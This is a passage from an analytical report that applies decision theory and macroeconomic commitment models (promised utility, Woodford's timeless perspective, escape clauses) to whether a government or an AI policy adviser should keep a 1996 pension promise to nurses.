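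The same reasoning extends to threats. In an example from abramdemski and JoshuaFox, Alice says she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, and he steals something small. Under standard game theory, she should let it go, because revenge would harm her more than it would help. Under UDT, she may have reason to go through with it if the policy makes theft rare enough. A UDT adviser installed by a government to protect its pensioners might therefore recommend harsh penalties that no longer do any good.

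Some promises were bad policy from the start. Suppose the 1996 government had promised hospital managers an extra pension to win their votes, and no manager would have left without it. Judged from 1996, paying the pension achieves nothing for the public, so UDT may recommend breaking the promise. There would be a case for keeping it only if the public couldn't tell worthwhile promises from worthless ones. Then "keep every promise" might have been a better policy than "keep the good ones", because breaking the promise to the managers would have made the nurses doubt their own pensions.

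### Whose prior, and from what date

A government has no obvious prior. Paying the nurses in full can be the best policy as judged from 1996, but by 2025 they had done nearly all of their work, and a UDT adviser that started from that date would agree with the present-welfare adviser that the trim is better. To favor keeping the promise, the UDT adviser has to start from a date before the nurses relied on the promise, and UDT doesn't specify that date. Economists face a similar choice in Michael Woodford's timeless perspective, under which a central bank acts today as it would have wished, long ago, to commit itself to act.

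An AI adviser makes the choice harder. One proposal, in a comment under Dai's post, is that an AI should respond to each input as its creator, with unlimited time to prepare, would have wanted. But whoever builds an adviser in 2026 already knows that the nurses stayed. If that knowledge goes into the prior, histories in which the nurses left get no weight, and the adviser recommends the trim. To avoid this, someone would have to give it a prior in which the nurses' decision was still open.

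The natural choice is the date of the promise and what was publicly known then, because that is when the nurses began to decide. I think this choice is right for the nurses, but it gives the promise a role that UDT doesn't.

The prior also has to cover bargains that never took place. A commenter on Nesov's post invented "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. With Nesov's figures, refusing becomes the better policy once the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega exceeds about a third. Others replied that we have no more reason to expect No-mega than its opposite, so the two cancel out. That reply works for imaginary beings, but a real government can face both kinds of audience. Nurses accept lower wages from a government that they expect to protect pensions, while lenders may charge less interest to one that they expect to cut pensions in a crisis. The value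 of a promise-keeping policy depends on how much each group matters, and people with different reasonable priors could disagree about that.

### Whether people predict well enough

The hitchhiker should pay because the driver's decision to pick him up depends on whether he would really pay. She only has to predict this slightly better than a coin toss would, because the payment is so small compared with the loss from being left behind. Wapner (2024) puts real lie detection at between 70 and 80 per cent accuracy. At 70 per cent, a man who would pay expects to lose about $301,000, compared with $700,000 for a man who would refuse.

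Public promises offer a smaller margin. Let r measure how far the nurses' expectations in 1996 depended on how the government would really choose in 2026, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). UDT favours paying in full if

r × B > G

where B is the value of the nursing that the hospitals would have lost if everyone had been certain of the trim, and G is the welfare gained by trimming. Over twenty years of retirement, G is about 154,000 units. If certainty about the trim would have driven away 10,000 nurses, each worth 40 units to patients over her career, B is 400,000, so r has to be at least 0.39.

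It may well have been lower. Ciani and colleagues found that European workers' estimates of the chance of a pension reform rose by only about 10 percentage points in the year before a reform. This is a crude guide to r, since some workers may have expected the reform for years, but forecasts thirty years ahead are unlikely to be better. The nurses of 1996 probably relied on the government's record and on what their colleagues told them. That evidence would have been the same whatever an AI system advised in 2026. If r is low enough, a UDT adviser recommends the trim, and the nurses lose their money because they could not forecast the advice well.

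A defender of UDT can reply that the nurses only had to predict the kind of reasoning that finance ministries use, which changes slowly. This raises r somewhat, though it is hard to say by how much. The argument is stronger for promises governments make from now on. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that a CDT agent treats other people's predictions as fixed while it considers its options, even if the predictor has direct access to its decision process. That assumption looks odd for an adviser that a recruit could question directly before accepting a job.

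### Why pay once the benefit is in hand

Even with perfect prediction, the hitchhiker who has reached the city loses nothing by keeping the $1,000. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, accepts that people who leave money behind in such puzzles tend to end up richer, but denies that this makes leaving it rational. He argues that the predictor has rewarded them for being disposed to act irrationally, and that someone standing in front of the money still does better by taking it.

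Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent who would take the money almost never gets the chance. They add that CDT fails by its own standard, because a CDT agent who could rewrite its decision procedure would stop using CDT for future problems of this kind. Some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this and hold that it can be rational to plan one thing and later do another.

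The most uncomfortable case for UDT's defenders is William MacAskill's "Bomb". In the version in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, you must take one of two boxes. The left one visibly contains a live bomb, and the right one will cover your living room in glitter. A long-dead predictor, wrong once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb there only if it expected you to choose the right box. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box and burn to death, because the policy of choosing left would almost always have saved you a few hours of cleaning.

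*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tries to make this less strange by separating decision theory, which identifies the rational act, from "commitment theory", which covers how you should bind your future self. You commit now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, and you pay the driver later because you are that kind of person. On this account, you don't have to believe that paying is rational once you are in the city.

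A government choosing an adviser might find this attractive, because it can ask which adviser would be best to have without deciding what rationality is. But the answer still depends on when the government asks. A CDT agent that redesigned itself would keep using CDT for any problem already under way. A ministry reasoning this way in 2026 would install an adviser that keeps every worthwhile promise made from 2026 onward but still cuts the pension promised to nurses in 1996. To protect that pension, the ministry would have to take the updateless view of a decision it can no longer influence, and a causal theorist will see no reason to do so.

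### Soto's trade-off between learning and strategy

Martin Soto, who has worked on updateless decision theory with Abram Demski, thinks the theory faces a trade-off that no improved version will remove. Learning more helps an agent adapt its actions to the world, but if others can foresee how the agent will respond to what it learns, they can exploit that response.

He illustrates this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who watches the other and swerves when necessary will never crash, but an opponent who knows this will drive straight at him. The first driver would do better to commit to driving straight before he learns anything about his opponent. If both drivers reason this way, they crash. Similarly, a finance ministry could rule out any concession and a nurses' union could vow to strike until it gets one,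 each before finding out what the other would accept.

Soto argues that others could still exploit an agent that learns everything first and then decides which facts to act on, because that decision would itself depend on the facts. If it didn't, the agent would be relying entirely on its prior. Defenders of UDT reply that an updateless agent never has to fear information, because it can always respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but he worries that the earlier self had to choose what to respond to when it understood the situation least.

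For a single pension promise, it is fairly easy to decide which facts the policy should respond to. It should respond to rising lifespans but not to the fact that the nurses have finished their work. Soto's argument is stronger against a government that tries to fix one policy for all its promises indefinitely, because the government's prior will leave out possibilities that nobody has thought of. When to revise a policy after such a surprise is a separate problem, covered later in this report.

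### Binding institutions instead

A causal theorist can accept that reliable promises are valuable and still reject UDT. On this view, a government that wants its promises to be believed should arrange beforehand that keeping them will be the best choice when the time comes. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In Kavka's story, the son suggests signing an agreement to give all your money to your least favourite political party if you don't drink the toxin. The story remains a puzzle only because the billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements.

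Governments face no such ban and can sign contracts that courts will enforce, put money into a separate fund or protect accrued rights by law. Yudkowsky and Soares object that binding oneself takes foresight and resources, while an agent who simply acts as if bound needs neither. This is a fair objection for an agent whose decision procedure others can read. But a nurse in 1996 could not check which decision theory a ministry would follow thirty years later, whereas she could read a contract or ask her union to. The causal theorist's advice is therefore more practical for most new promises.

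Precommitment comes too late for a promise that an earlier government made but did not protect. If the ministry could cut the nurses' pension lawfully and without losing trust, the causal theorist has to accept the cut or find a reason against it in the ministry's values.

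## How a past promise can be written into an optimiser's objective

Economists have a way to put a reason for keeping past promises into the ministry's objective. The adviser still chooses afresh at each date, but its starting situation includes the promises it has inherited.

An optimiser that works step by step needs a description of the present, which economists call the state. For the pension decision in 2026, the state would normally include the ministry's budget, the number of retired nurses and the number of poor families. It would leave out the 1996 offer, because that doesn't limit what the ministry can do next. Adding the offer to the state allows an adviser that has inherited a promise to decide differently from one that hasn't.

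### Promised utility

One way to write a past promise into an optimiser's objective is to record how well off the promisee has to be. Spear and Srivastava (1987), in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, studied an employer and a worker who deal with each other indefinitely. A good contract makes pay depend on past results. They showed that the employer can replace the worker's entire history with a single number, the welfare the worker can still expect from the contract. Economists call this number promised utility.

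If the employer owes the worker v, then

v = u(c) + d·v′

where u(c) is the worker's welfare from this period's pay, v′ is what the employer will owe next period, and d is the discount factor. The employer can choose any pay and any new promise that satisfy the equation. Ignoring discounting, an employer who owes 10 units and delivers 1 this year starts next year owing 9. A ministry that recorded its debt to the nurses in this way could pay them more in early retirement and less later, if they valued both schedules equally. It could not cut their pension and give them nothing in return.

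Clymo and Lanteri (2016), in *Fiscal Policy with Limited-Time Commitment*, credit Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti with the 1990 result that promised utility can summarise everything relevant in the past. They add that Kydland and Prescott proposed a similar method in 1980, three years after showing why re-optimising fails. Golosov, Tsyvinski and Werquin (2016), in *Recursive Contracts and Endogenously Incomplete Markets*, use promised utility to design social insurance for people whose needs the government can't observe. This method turns one long problem into a series of almost static ones. Their basic version assumes that the government can commit itself, since recording a promise doesn't force the government to keep it.

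### A two-period example

The following example is a stripped-down version of a model in Woodford (2010), *Optimal Monetary Stabilization Policy*. A central bank dislikes inflation and also dislikes output above or below its sustainable level. An oil shock pushes prices up this period. Firms look ahead when they set prices, so inflation now (π₁) equals the inflation people expect next period, plus output (x₁), plus the shock of 1. If people forecast correctly,

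π₁ = π₂ + x₁ + 1

Next period is the last, and inflation then equals output, so π₂ = x₂. The bank's loss is

π₁² + x₁² + π₂² + x₂²

A bank with discretion will choose zero inflation and zero output next period, and people expect this. Its best choice now is to split the shock evenly, with inflation of 0.5 and output of −0.5, for a loss of 0.50.

Suppose the bank instead promises inflation of −0.2 next period and people believe it. Firms raise prices less now, so only 0.8 of the shock is left to split between inflation and output. Inflation is 0.4, output is −0.4 and the loss this period is 0.32. Keeping the promise adds a loss of 0.08 next period, which brings the total to 0.40, the lowest that any promise can give.

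| | Inflation and output now | Inflation and output next period | Loss now | Loss next period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Promise believed and kept | 0.4 and −0.4 | −0.2 and −0.2 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Promise believed and dropped | 0.4 and −0.4 | 0 and 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |

When the next period arrives, a bank that re-optimises compares 0.08 with zero and drops the promise. People who foresee this don't believe the promise, so the loss is 0.50 again. Alan Blinder's remedy, to stop aiming for an unattainable level of employment, doesn't help because this bank never had that aim.

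### Carrying forward a price

Recording the promise of −0.2 as a binding constraint would solve the problem. *Recursive Contracts* (Marcet and Marimon, 2019) instead summarises past commitments in a variable that the optimiser carries forward. Step-by-step optimisers usually rely on the Bellman equation, which describes the best plan as the best action now followed by the best plan from whatever state results. The best plan with promises doesn't satisfy this equation, because its later steps are no longer the best ones when they fall due. It does satisfy a similar equation once the new variable is added to the state. Marcet and Marimon build this variable from Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much the objective would improve if a constraint were relaxed slightly.

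In the example, if people expect inflation of p next period, the loss this period is (1 + p)²/2. At p = −0.2, this loss rises at a rate of 0.8 for each unit of extra expected inflation, so 0.8 is the price of the promise. Next period, the bank adds it to its objective and minimises

2π₂² + 0.8π₂

The answer is −0.2. The bank has re-optimised and still kept its promise, because its objective now includes the effect of its choice on the earlier period, which is the term that dropped out of Kydland and Prescott's equation.

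Svensson and Woodford (2003), in *Implementing Optimal Policy through Inflation-Forecast Targeting*, turn the idea into a routine for central banks. At each meeting, the bank looks up the Lagrange multiplier it recorded last time, adds the corresponding term to its loss function, chooses the best forecast and records a new multiplier for the next meeting. A bank that acts with discretion in effect resets the multiplier to zero every time.

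A penalty on inflation works better than a fixed promise when there is an unexpected shock. Suppose another shock of 1 arrives unexpectedly next period. A bank bound to inflation of exactly −0.2 would have to push output down to −1.2, for a loss of 1.48. A bank that uses the penalty chooses inflation of 0.3 and output of −0.7, for a loss of 0.58. A bank with no promise to keep would lose 0.50, so keeping this one adds only 0.08 to the loss. If such shocks average out to zero, inflation still averages −0.2, as people expected.

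Writing a past promise into the objective doesn't guarantee that people will expect the good outcome. In Svensson and Woodford's model, fear of inflation can cause inflation even when the central bank follows the routine exactly. So they suggest that the bank also commit to raising interest rates whenever firms' plans imply more inflation than it has forecast.

### A weight for the nurses

A pension promise can be written into an AI adviser's objective as an extra weight on the promisee's welfare. Suppose a nurse with a promised pension of 20,000 and a poor family have 30,000 between them. Without that weight, the ministry's adviser would split the money evenly. If the nurse's welfare counts twice as much as the family's, the adviser leaves the pension at 20,000, even though no rule forbids cutting it.

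The weight also determines how a shortfall is shared. If a recession reduced the 30,000 to 24,000, an adviser using this weight would pay the nurse 16,000 and the family 8,000, whereas one bound to the original sum would pay her 20,000 and leave the family 4,000. The right choice depends on what the nurses were told in 1996 about hard times.

Dávila and Schaab (2022) reach a similar result in *Optimal Monetary Policy with Heterogeneous Agents*, though it may seem perverse to count a poor family's gain for less than a nurse's loss. The central bank in their model gives everyone's welfare equal weight, so it is tempted to cut interest rates to help indebted households, for whom extra money matters most. People anticipate this, which raises inflation. To carry out the best long-run plan, the bank needs an objective that penalises both inflation and those households' welfare gains. In their calculations,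 the wish to redistribute produces more excess inflation than the usual wish to raise employment.

Cole and Kubler point out in *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries, and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets* that Marcet and Marimon's version of the method needs a curved trade-off between the parties' interests. If an adviser simply added up incomes, and nurses and families counted equally, every split of the 30,000 would be equally good, and the adviser couldn't tell from the weight whether the promise was 20,000 or 18,000. Cole and Kubler show how to extend the method to such cases.

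### The timeless perspective

At the first meeting, the bank has no earlier price to use. Setting the price at zero gives the best plan from today onward, but that plan treats today differently from every later date. In the earlier inflation example, where people expected zero inflation, the best plan would be 1 per cent inflation this year and zero in every later year. If the bank drew up a new plan five years later, it would again want surprise inflation "just this once", in Svensson and Woodford's phrase.

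Woodford's timeless perspective removes the special treatment of the first year. The bank follows the policy it would have committed itself to at some unspecified time in the past, taking into account the policy's effect on everyone's expectations since then. It accepts a constraint on its first step that it would also want to obey at every later step. In the inflation example, it sets inflation at zero this year too and gives up a one-off gain of 2.

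The approach also covers changes in the bank's beliefs about the economy. New data arrive constantly, so a bank that kept its plan only until it revised its model would always have an excuse to start again. Woodford says such a commitment would be "indistinguishable from discretion". He wants the bank to choose a timeless policy again at each revision, so that it never uses a revision to spring a surprise. An AI adviser would need the same discipline each time its developers retrained or replaced it.

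Svensson and Woodford find that infinitely many starting constraints qualify, although in models like theirs the resulting policies differ only in effects that fade over time. Other economists object that the policy isn't the best constant one. *Optimal Monetary Policy Rules from a Timeless Perspective* argues for ranking rules by their average performance across all starting conditions, which can favour a different rule. Woodford replies that this method also judges policy from an imaginary starting point, behind a kind of "veil of ignorance". It also gives each rule a different imaginary start, so a rule could rank higher because it was judged under more favourable conditions.

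### How it differs from updateless decision theory

The timeless perspective closely resembles UDT. Both evaluate a choice by what the policy behind it was worth before people formed their expectations, and give no weight to the promise itself. They can also require a government to follow a policy that nobody announced.

UDT needs a starting date, whereas Woodford moves the date so far back that its exact position hardly matters. This works for inflation because a central bank controls it repeatedly under similar conditions. The nurses' scheme ran only once and has no long-run pattern to settle into, so somebody would still have to choose 1996 as the starting date.

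A timeless central bank and a UDT adviser also treat new facts differently. The bank uses its latest model and treats only past expectations as still open, while the adviser keeps its original prior. Suppose research showed that the epidemic behind the nurses' standby payment could never have happened. An adviser with a UDT prior from 1996 would still pay. One that followed Woodford's advice on revising models would work out which policy would have been best given the research, and would see no reason to pay. If the epidemic had been a real risk that didn't happen, both would pay.

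The timeless perspective assumes that people forecast policy correctly on average, so how well they predict matters less. In the nurses' case, r measures how far their expectations depended on the government's real choice. The assumption sets r at 1, so the adviser recommends paying in full. A UDT adviser would have to estimate r, and would recommend the trim if r was too low.

Svensson and Woodford also give a more ordinary reason for accepting the constraint. Acting on a rule now makes it more credible that the bank will follow it later. This reason no longer applies once a government doesn't need future trust, whereas the argument for UDT applies even to a government's last decision.

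### Letting old promises fade

Brendon and Ellison (2018), in *Time-Consistently Undominated Policies*, doubt that policymakers should stay committed to a plan chosen for one privileged date. In some models of social insurance, the best plan at the start drives almost everyone's consumption towards zero in the long run, even though the planner cares about everyone equally.

No plan can be best at every date, so the aim is to find plans that remain defensible at every date. A plan fails if some alternative is better at every current and future date. It also fails if it includes a poor choice from a set of options where time inconsistency doesn't arise. Plans that pass both tests at all dates are called "time-consistently undominated".

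The timeless policy can do worse than an alternative. Suppose, in a version of the inflation problem, that the bank wants output 2 points above its sustainable level, and each point of permanent inflation permanently raises output by 0.1 points. Zero inflation, the timeless choice, gives a loss of 4 every year. Inflation of 0.2 gives 0.2² + 1.98², or about 3.96. The improvement is tiny, and it shrinks as the discount factor approaches 1, which supports Woodford's view that the choice between such rules matters little in practice.

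The larger difference is that the weight on an old promise can persist indefinitely under the usual best plan, but decays at roughly the discount rate in an undominated plan. At 3 per cent a year, 41 per cent of the weight would remain after thirty years. If an adviser applied this decay to the nurse's extra weight, her welfare in 2026 would count 1.41 times as much as the family's instead of twice as much, and the adviser would cut her pension to about 17,600.

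That would misuse the idea. Brendon and Ellison assume that the government can bind itself, and they ask what it should promise in the first place. A government that followed them in 1996 would probably have offered the nurses higher salaries and a smaller pension, then paid the pension in full.

### Governments that can commit for a few years

Clymo and Lanteri ask how much commitment a government needs. In their model, each government inherits the policies for the next few periods and can choose only the policy that comes after them. Suppose this year's government sets next year's taxes, and those taxes fully determine what people will consume next year. People can then rely on that level of consumption when they plan this year. If each government does the same for its successor, and the first policies are the right ones, the result is the same plan that a government able to bind itself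 for ever would choose.

The commitment has to last as long as people rely on it. In models without capital, it must last as long as the government's longest bonds, so ten years if those are ten-year bonds. In models with capital, it must cover the period over which the government has to balance its budget, and if there is no such requirement, no finite commitment is enough. In one case where a limited commitment is not enough, a single year still recovers about a third of the welfare lost by having none. That gain is equivalent to a permanent rise in consumption of about 1.7 per cent.

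How long a commitment is guaranteed to last matters more than how long it lasts on average. Even where guaranteeing a plan for one year gives the same outcome as committing to it fully, a government that keeps its plan for one year on average but might abandon it in any year can end up closer to the outcome with no commitment. By the same logic, a law that froze pension rules for five years would help a nurse about to retire but not one choosing a career, who would need the rules fixed for at least thirty years.

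### What training has to include

A reward is the score that developers use to train an AI system. If it depends only on present conditions, it can't represent a promise unless the promise is among those conditions. In the two-period example, the economy looks the same at the start of the second period whether or not the bank promised −0.2, with the same options and the same losses. An adviser given only inflation and output must therefore recommend the same policy in both cases, however long it trains. Svensson and Woodford similarly prove that a central bank can't carry out the best plan with a procedure based only on forecasts.

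The promise has to appear in both the reward and the information the adviser receives. If the adviser can read the promise but the reward doesn't depend on it, training teaches the adviser to ignore it. Now suppose the reward includes the penalty of 0.8 whenever there was a promise, but the adviser can't see whether there was one. If half the training cases include a promise, the adviser learns to treat the penalty as 0.4 in every case and recommends inflation of −0.1. This only half-keeps the promises that exist, and it causes needless deflation where there are none.

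Developers could score the adviser on whole histories that begin before the promise, with simulated workers who forecast its later choices. An adviser that kept its promises would then score higher because the workers would have trusted it, so developers would not need to add a penalty for broken promises. The adviser would still need a record of its promises, and the simulated workers would have to forecast about as well as real ones.

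An adviser's economic model can also hide the problem. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) studies a setting in which every policy move takes the public by surprise. In this setting, if the policymaker knows how the economy works, re-optimising every period leads on average to the plan it would have chosen at the start. An adviser built on such a model would find no disadvantage in re-optimising, because nobody in the model acts on a promise. The paper treats announced policies separately, since announcements change what people expect.

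### Which promises, at what price, and who records them

The method adds a term wherever people's expectations about policy changed their earlier behaviour, whether or not anyone made a promise. Families build on the flood plain because they expect levees, so the term counts against building levees. Somebody still has to decide which expectations a government must honour.

The penalty terms an objective needs also depend on the model. Dávila and Schaab needed a second penalty once their model included households in debt. Sun (2026), in *Risk Capacity and Optimal Monetary Policy*, finds another temptation, which is to use surprise inflation to shift wealth to investors who borrow to hold risky assets. An adviser built on an older model would have no term to offset that temptation.

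An error in the recorded price can cancel the benefit of a promise. If the bank in the two-period example recorded 1.6 instead of 0.8, it would choose inflation of −0.4. The total loss would then be 0.50 even if people foresaw this, the same as with no promise. In the nurses' case, nobody recorded a price in 1996. The ministry could use the weight of 2 that reproduces the promised pension, but that would protect an offer far more generous than the hospitals needed. Otherwise it would have to estimate what the promise was worth at the time, which requires knowing how many nurses would have left without it.

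Whoever keeps the record can also falsify it. For example, a bank that wanted to do less could enter 0.4 in the record and deliver inflation of −0.1. Svensson and Woodford suggest that publishing the bank's decisions and forecasts may make the bank more likely to honour them, but they don't try to explain what stops it from going back to its original objective.

A public statistic can sometimes record the promise. Woodford shows that a central bank can follow the best plan by keeping a weighted sum of the price level and output constant. In the two-period example, both weights are one. After the first period, prices are up by 0.4 and output is at −0.4, so the sum is zero. To keep it at zero in the next period, the bank has to set both inflation and output at −0.2, as it promised. The promise is then visible in the price index, which a body other than the central bank can compile. For a pension,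 the equivalent would be a yearly statement of what each nurse has earned, with a copy for her to keep.

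## When a past commitment should give way

An adviser that gives weight to every recorded promise will also keep some that have turned out badly. The officials of 2026 know far more about their country than the ministers who wrote the nurses' offer in 1996, and each old promise limits how they can use that knowledge. This is the best argument for letting commitments give way. How much freedom it justifies in departing from them depends on what the government knows and who can check that knowledge.

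### What the government knows and others can't check

Halac and Yared (2014), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks*, point out that the choice between commitment and flexibility is hard only when the government is inclined to overspend and also knows things that nobody else can verify. If the government wanted exactly what the public wants, the public could leave every decision to it. The public could write a complete plan for every situation if anyone could check what the government knows.

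Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, apply this to a government that divides national income between public services (g) and private consumption (c). Society's welfare is

θU(g) + W(c)

where θ measures how much the country needs public services this year. Only the government observes θ, and it maximises θU(g)/β + W(c) instead. Because β is below 1, it overvalues public services. A constitution can forbid some budgets, but it can't fine the government or reward it.

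Amador and colleagues prove that the best constitution always limits high spending. A simple cap is enough as long as the likelihood of each level of need doesn't fall too steeply as need rises. Suppose U and W are logarithms, the country has 90 billion to divide, θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, and β is 0.8. The best cap is then 50 billion.

| Need (θ) | Spending society wants | Spending if the government is free | Spending under the cap |
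|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| 1 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.25 | 50 | 54.9 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 54 | 58.7 | 50 |

Society would never want to spend more than 54 billion, so a government that asks for more reveals its bias. The best cap is lower, at 50 billion, because it also restrains governments with more moderate needs, though it leaves a government facing the greatest need 4 billion short. The cap should be tighter when the bias is stronger, and if the government valued services twice as much as society does, the best rule would fix spending at 45 billion whatever the need.

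A pension promise sets a minimum, so the ministry may pay more than 20,000 but not less. The argument for flexibility is weak in the nurses' case. The ministry wants to cut their pension because poor families would gain more from the money, and anyone can look up both groups' incomes. The government of 1996 could have included an exception based on those incomes in its offer, but it didn't.

Flexibility is worth more when a government faces needs that last for years. Halac and Yared find that the best rule in that case punishes high spending this year with excessively loose limits next year. This deters a government with low needs from exaggerating them, because it expects its needs to stay low, which would make loose limits more harmful to it. But when next year comes, the government would rather choose sensible limits, so it has a reason to abandon the rule. If it keeps to the rule, a long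 run of high needs can drive it into the largest debt it can carry, so even the plan that was best at the start can end badly for the people who inherit it.

### Escape clauses

An escape clause lets a government exceed a limit in stated circumstances. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) models a government that can spend freely up to a threshold and exceed it only after an audit has established its real need. In the example above, an audit would allow a government with a need of 1.5 to spend 54 billion.

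The threshold with an escape clause is the best arrangement available if audits are cheap enough. However cheap they are, auditing every request is never best, because auditing the largest ones is enough to stop a government with moderate needs from faking an emergency. If audits cost more, auditing only middling requests can be better, but the public must then enforce spending levels that everybody knows are wrong once the audit is over. If the public can't bind itself to do so, the threshold with an escape clause is best whenever any auditing is worthwhile.

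Germany, for example, has tightened the wording of such a clause. Until 2010, the government could depart from its fiscal rule if there was a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", a phrase that could describe most recessions. The later clause requires a natural disaster or an unusual emergency outside the government's control, and parliament has to approve both its use and a plan for paying back the excess borrowing.

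AI could make audits cheaper by checking a ministry's accounts and forecasts, which would let governments write more exceptions into their promises. But the theory depends on audits revealing the truth. A ministry that used its own AI adviser to audit its own request would get the exception without a real check.

Some events are too unusual to describe in advance. Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, give wars, commodity-price shocks, financial panics and major inventions as examples. They propose that a central bank follow a simple rule in normal times and override it, accepting some loss, when a large and poorly understood shock arrives.

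In the earlier inflation example, suppose random shocks move unemployment up or down by up to 4 points, with every size equally likely. A bank that always re-optimises has an average loss of 10.7, and one that always keeps inflation at zero has an average loss of 9.3. A bank that keeps inflation at zero unless the shock exceeds 2.5 points does better than both, with an average loss of 8.2. Because it follows the rule in most years, people expect inflation of about 0.5 per cent instead of 2.

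Flood and Isard stress that society has to think carefully about which circumstances count as abnormal, and they don't defend a bank that announces a rule and then ignores it. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, shows why even a well-meaning government has difficulty keeping to such a definition. Once people have set their wages, the government wants to use the escape clause for smaller shocks than it had planned, so the ideal trigger is time inconsistent.

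One remedy is to make policymakers personally worse off when they use the clause, for example through a pay cut or lost political support. A loss that falls on society as a whole isn't enough, because it doesn't align what the policymaker prefers at the time with what would have been best to promise.

But even a well-chosen penalty can leave two possible outcomes. Suppose the bank in the inflation example, with no shocks, incurs a penalty of 5 for departing from zero inflation. If people expect zero, it would gain only 2 by departing, so it keeps the rule. If they expect 2 per cent, it would gain 8, so it breaks the rule and inflation is 2 per cent, as they expected. A penalty of 2 is enough in Barthélemy and Mengus's scheme because the policy there adjusts to people's expectations, while this rule doesn't.

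Obstfeld was writing about European countries that had fixed their exchange rates but could change them in a crisis. Fear of a devaluation can raise wages and unemployment even while the rate holds, and he thought this probably described Italy at the time. Italy devalued and left the fixed-rate system in September 1992, though its large public debt would have worried investors under almost any exchange-rate rule. A pension clause for "fiscal emergencies" could have a similar effect. If nurses expected the ministry to use it, the hospitals would have to offer higher salaries, which would make a fiscal emergency more likely.

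A government that follows Rogoff's proposal and appoints a central banker who especially dislikes inflation can also keep the power to dismiss the banker, though using it would do the government some harm. In an extreme shock, the banker gives way to the government's wishes because dismissal becomes a real possibility. In ordinary times the banker can ignore those wishes, because dismissal would do the government more harm than good.

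The gold standard had an escape clause that worked for a long time. According to *Monetary Policy Regimes, the Gold Standard, and the Great Depression*, governments could stop exchanging paper money for gold during a war, and the public understood that they would resume at the original price afterwards. Britain stopped exchanging notes for gold in 1797, during its wars with France, and resumed at the old price in 1821.

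A government could not easily fake a war as an excuse to suspend gold payments, and lenders who waited got what it had promised them. *The gold standard as a rule* (Bordo and Kydland, 1990) describes England as the clearest case of a country that treated returning to gold at the old price after a war as a binding rule, followed by the United States. Many other countries seem to have treated it more as a goal. Keeping the promise could also hurt the economy. Britain returned to the old price in 1925, after the First World War, and abandoned gold in 1931 after years of high unemployment.

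Uncertainty can favour keeping an existing commitment, though it is more often used to argue for flexibility. *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules* (Haubrich and Ritter, 1995) treats a change of regime like an investment that is hard to undo. A government that keeps a rule this year can still break it next year, but if it breaks the rule now, it may have trouble committing itself again. The more uncertain the future, the more the government gains by waiting, whether it currently has a rule or discretion. In one of the paper's examples, a government that had not yet bound itself put off doing so in 30 per cent of cases, even though a permanent rule was better than permanent discretion in every case. For the nurses, though, this argument supports only a delay, and only if the ministry expects to learn something relevant to the decision.

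### Possibilities nobody thought of

An escape clause can cover a surprise if someone has imagined something like it. Updateless decision theory judges policies by an agent's original beliefs, but those beliefs may omit a possibility entirely. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a way to handle such omitted possibilities.

In its main example, Alice plays chicken against a driver who can predict what she will do. A normal driver will swerve if he foresees that she will drive straight whatever happens, so she adopts that policy. She doesn't consider that some drivers might go straight regardless until she sees that the other car isn't swerving.

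A closed-minded Alice ignores the new idea and crashes. An open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given to drivers who never swerve, had she thought of them at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. Suppose the payoffs are 1 for a win, −1 for swerving and −10 for a crash. Driving straight is the better policy if fewer than about 18 per cent of drivers never swerve, so she still drives straight if she should have put the figure at 5 per cent, but swerves if she should have put it at 30 per cent.

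The sight of the oncoming car only makes Alice aware that this could happen. She doesn't use it as evidence about which kind of driver she faces. If she simply re-optimised, she would swerve whenever a car kept coming.

In the nurses' case, suppose a new drug lets people live to 120, and nobody in 1996 had considered this. An open-minded adviser would ask how likely such a drug should have seemed in 1996, and what the offer would have included if people had taken that into account. It might well recommend a later pension age. It would not treat the fact that the nurses have finished their work as a reason for the trim, because everybody in 1996 knew that they eventually would.

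According to the post, an opponent can exploit this openness. If a normal driver knows that Alice will swerve once she thinks of reckless drivers, he can drive straight to make her think of them. Alice could refuse to revise her plan whenever doing so would let someone exploit her, but that may be the worse policy by her own fuller understanding. Under *open-minded updatelessness*, she accepts the exploitation on the ground that she would have made the same choice had she known everything from the start.

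One commenter objects that letting people revise their plans when they become aware of new strategies only moves the problem, because others will race to commit to strange strategies to influence them. The reply is that opponents gain only by making an agent aware of things it would have wanted to consider anyway. That is reasonable when the new possibility is real, but governments have trouble telling whether it is real or just an excuse to abandon a commitment.

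A ministry that wants to save money can almost always find something its predecessors didn't discuss, and an AI adviser can search much faster than officials. Suppose the adviser examines 100 developments since 1996. None of them justifies a cut, but each has a 2 per cent chance of seeming to. The chance that at least one will seem to justify a cut is about 87 per cent. A fair review would also look for surprises that favour the nurses, such as an epidemic that made their work far more dangerous than expected.

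It would also ask whether the event was unforeseen or merely unwelcome. Actuaries in 1996 knew people might live longer than forecast. The government took on at least part of that risk by promising a fixed pension for life.

### Should people plan for the rules to change?

Economists and lawyers have a separate argument about people who lose when the law changes. Louis Kaplow's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) compares legal changes to market changes. Nobody compensates a shop owner when a competitor opens next door, so the owner has good reason to consider that risk before signing a lease. If the government compensates people for legal changes, or exempts them from new rules, they have less reason to plan for those changes.

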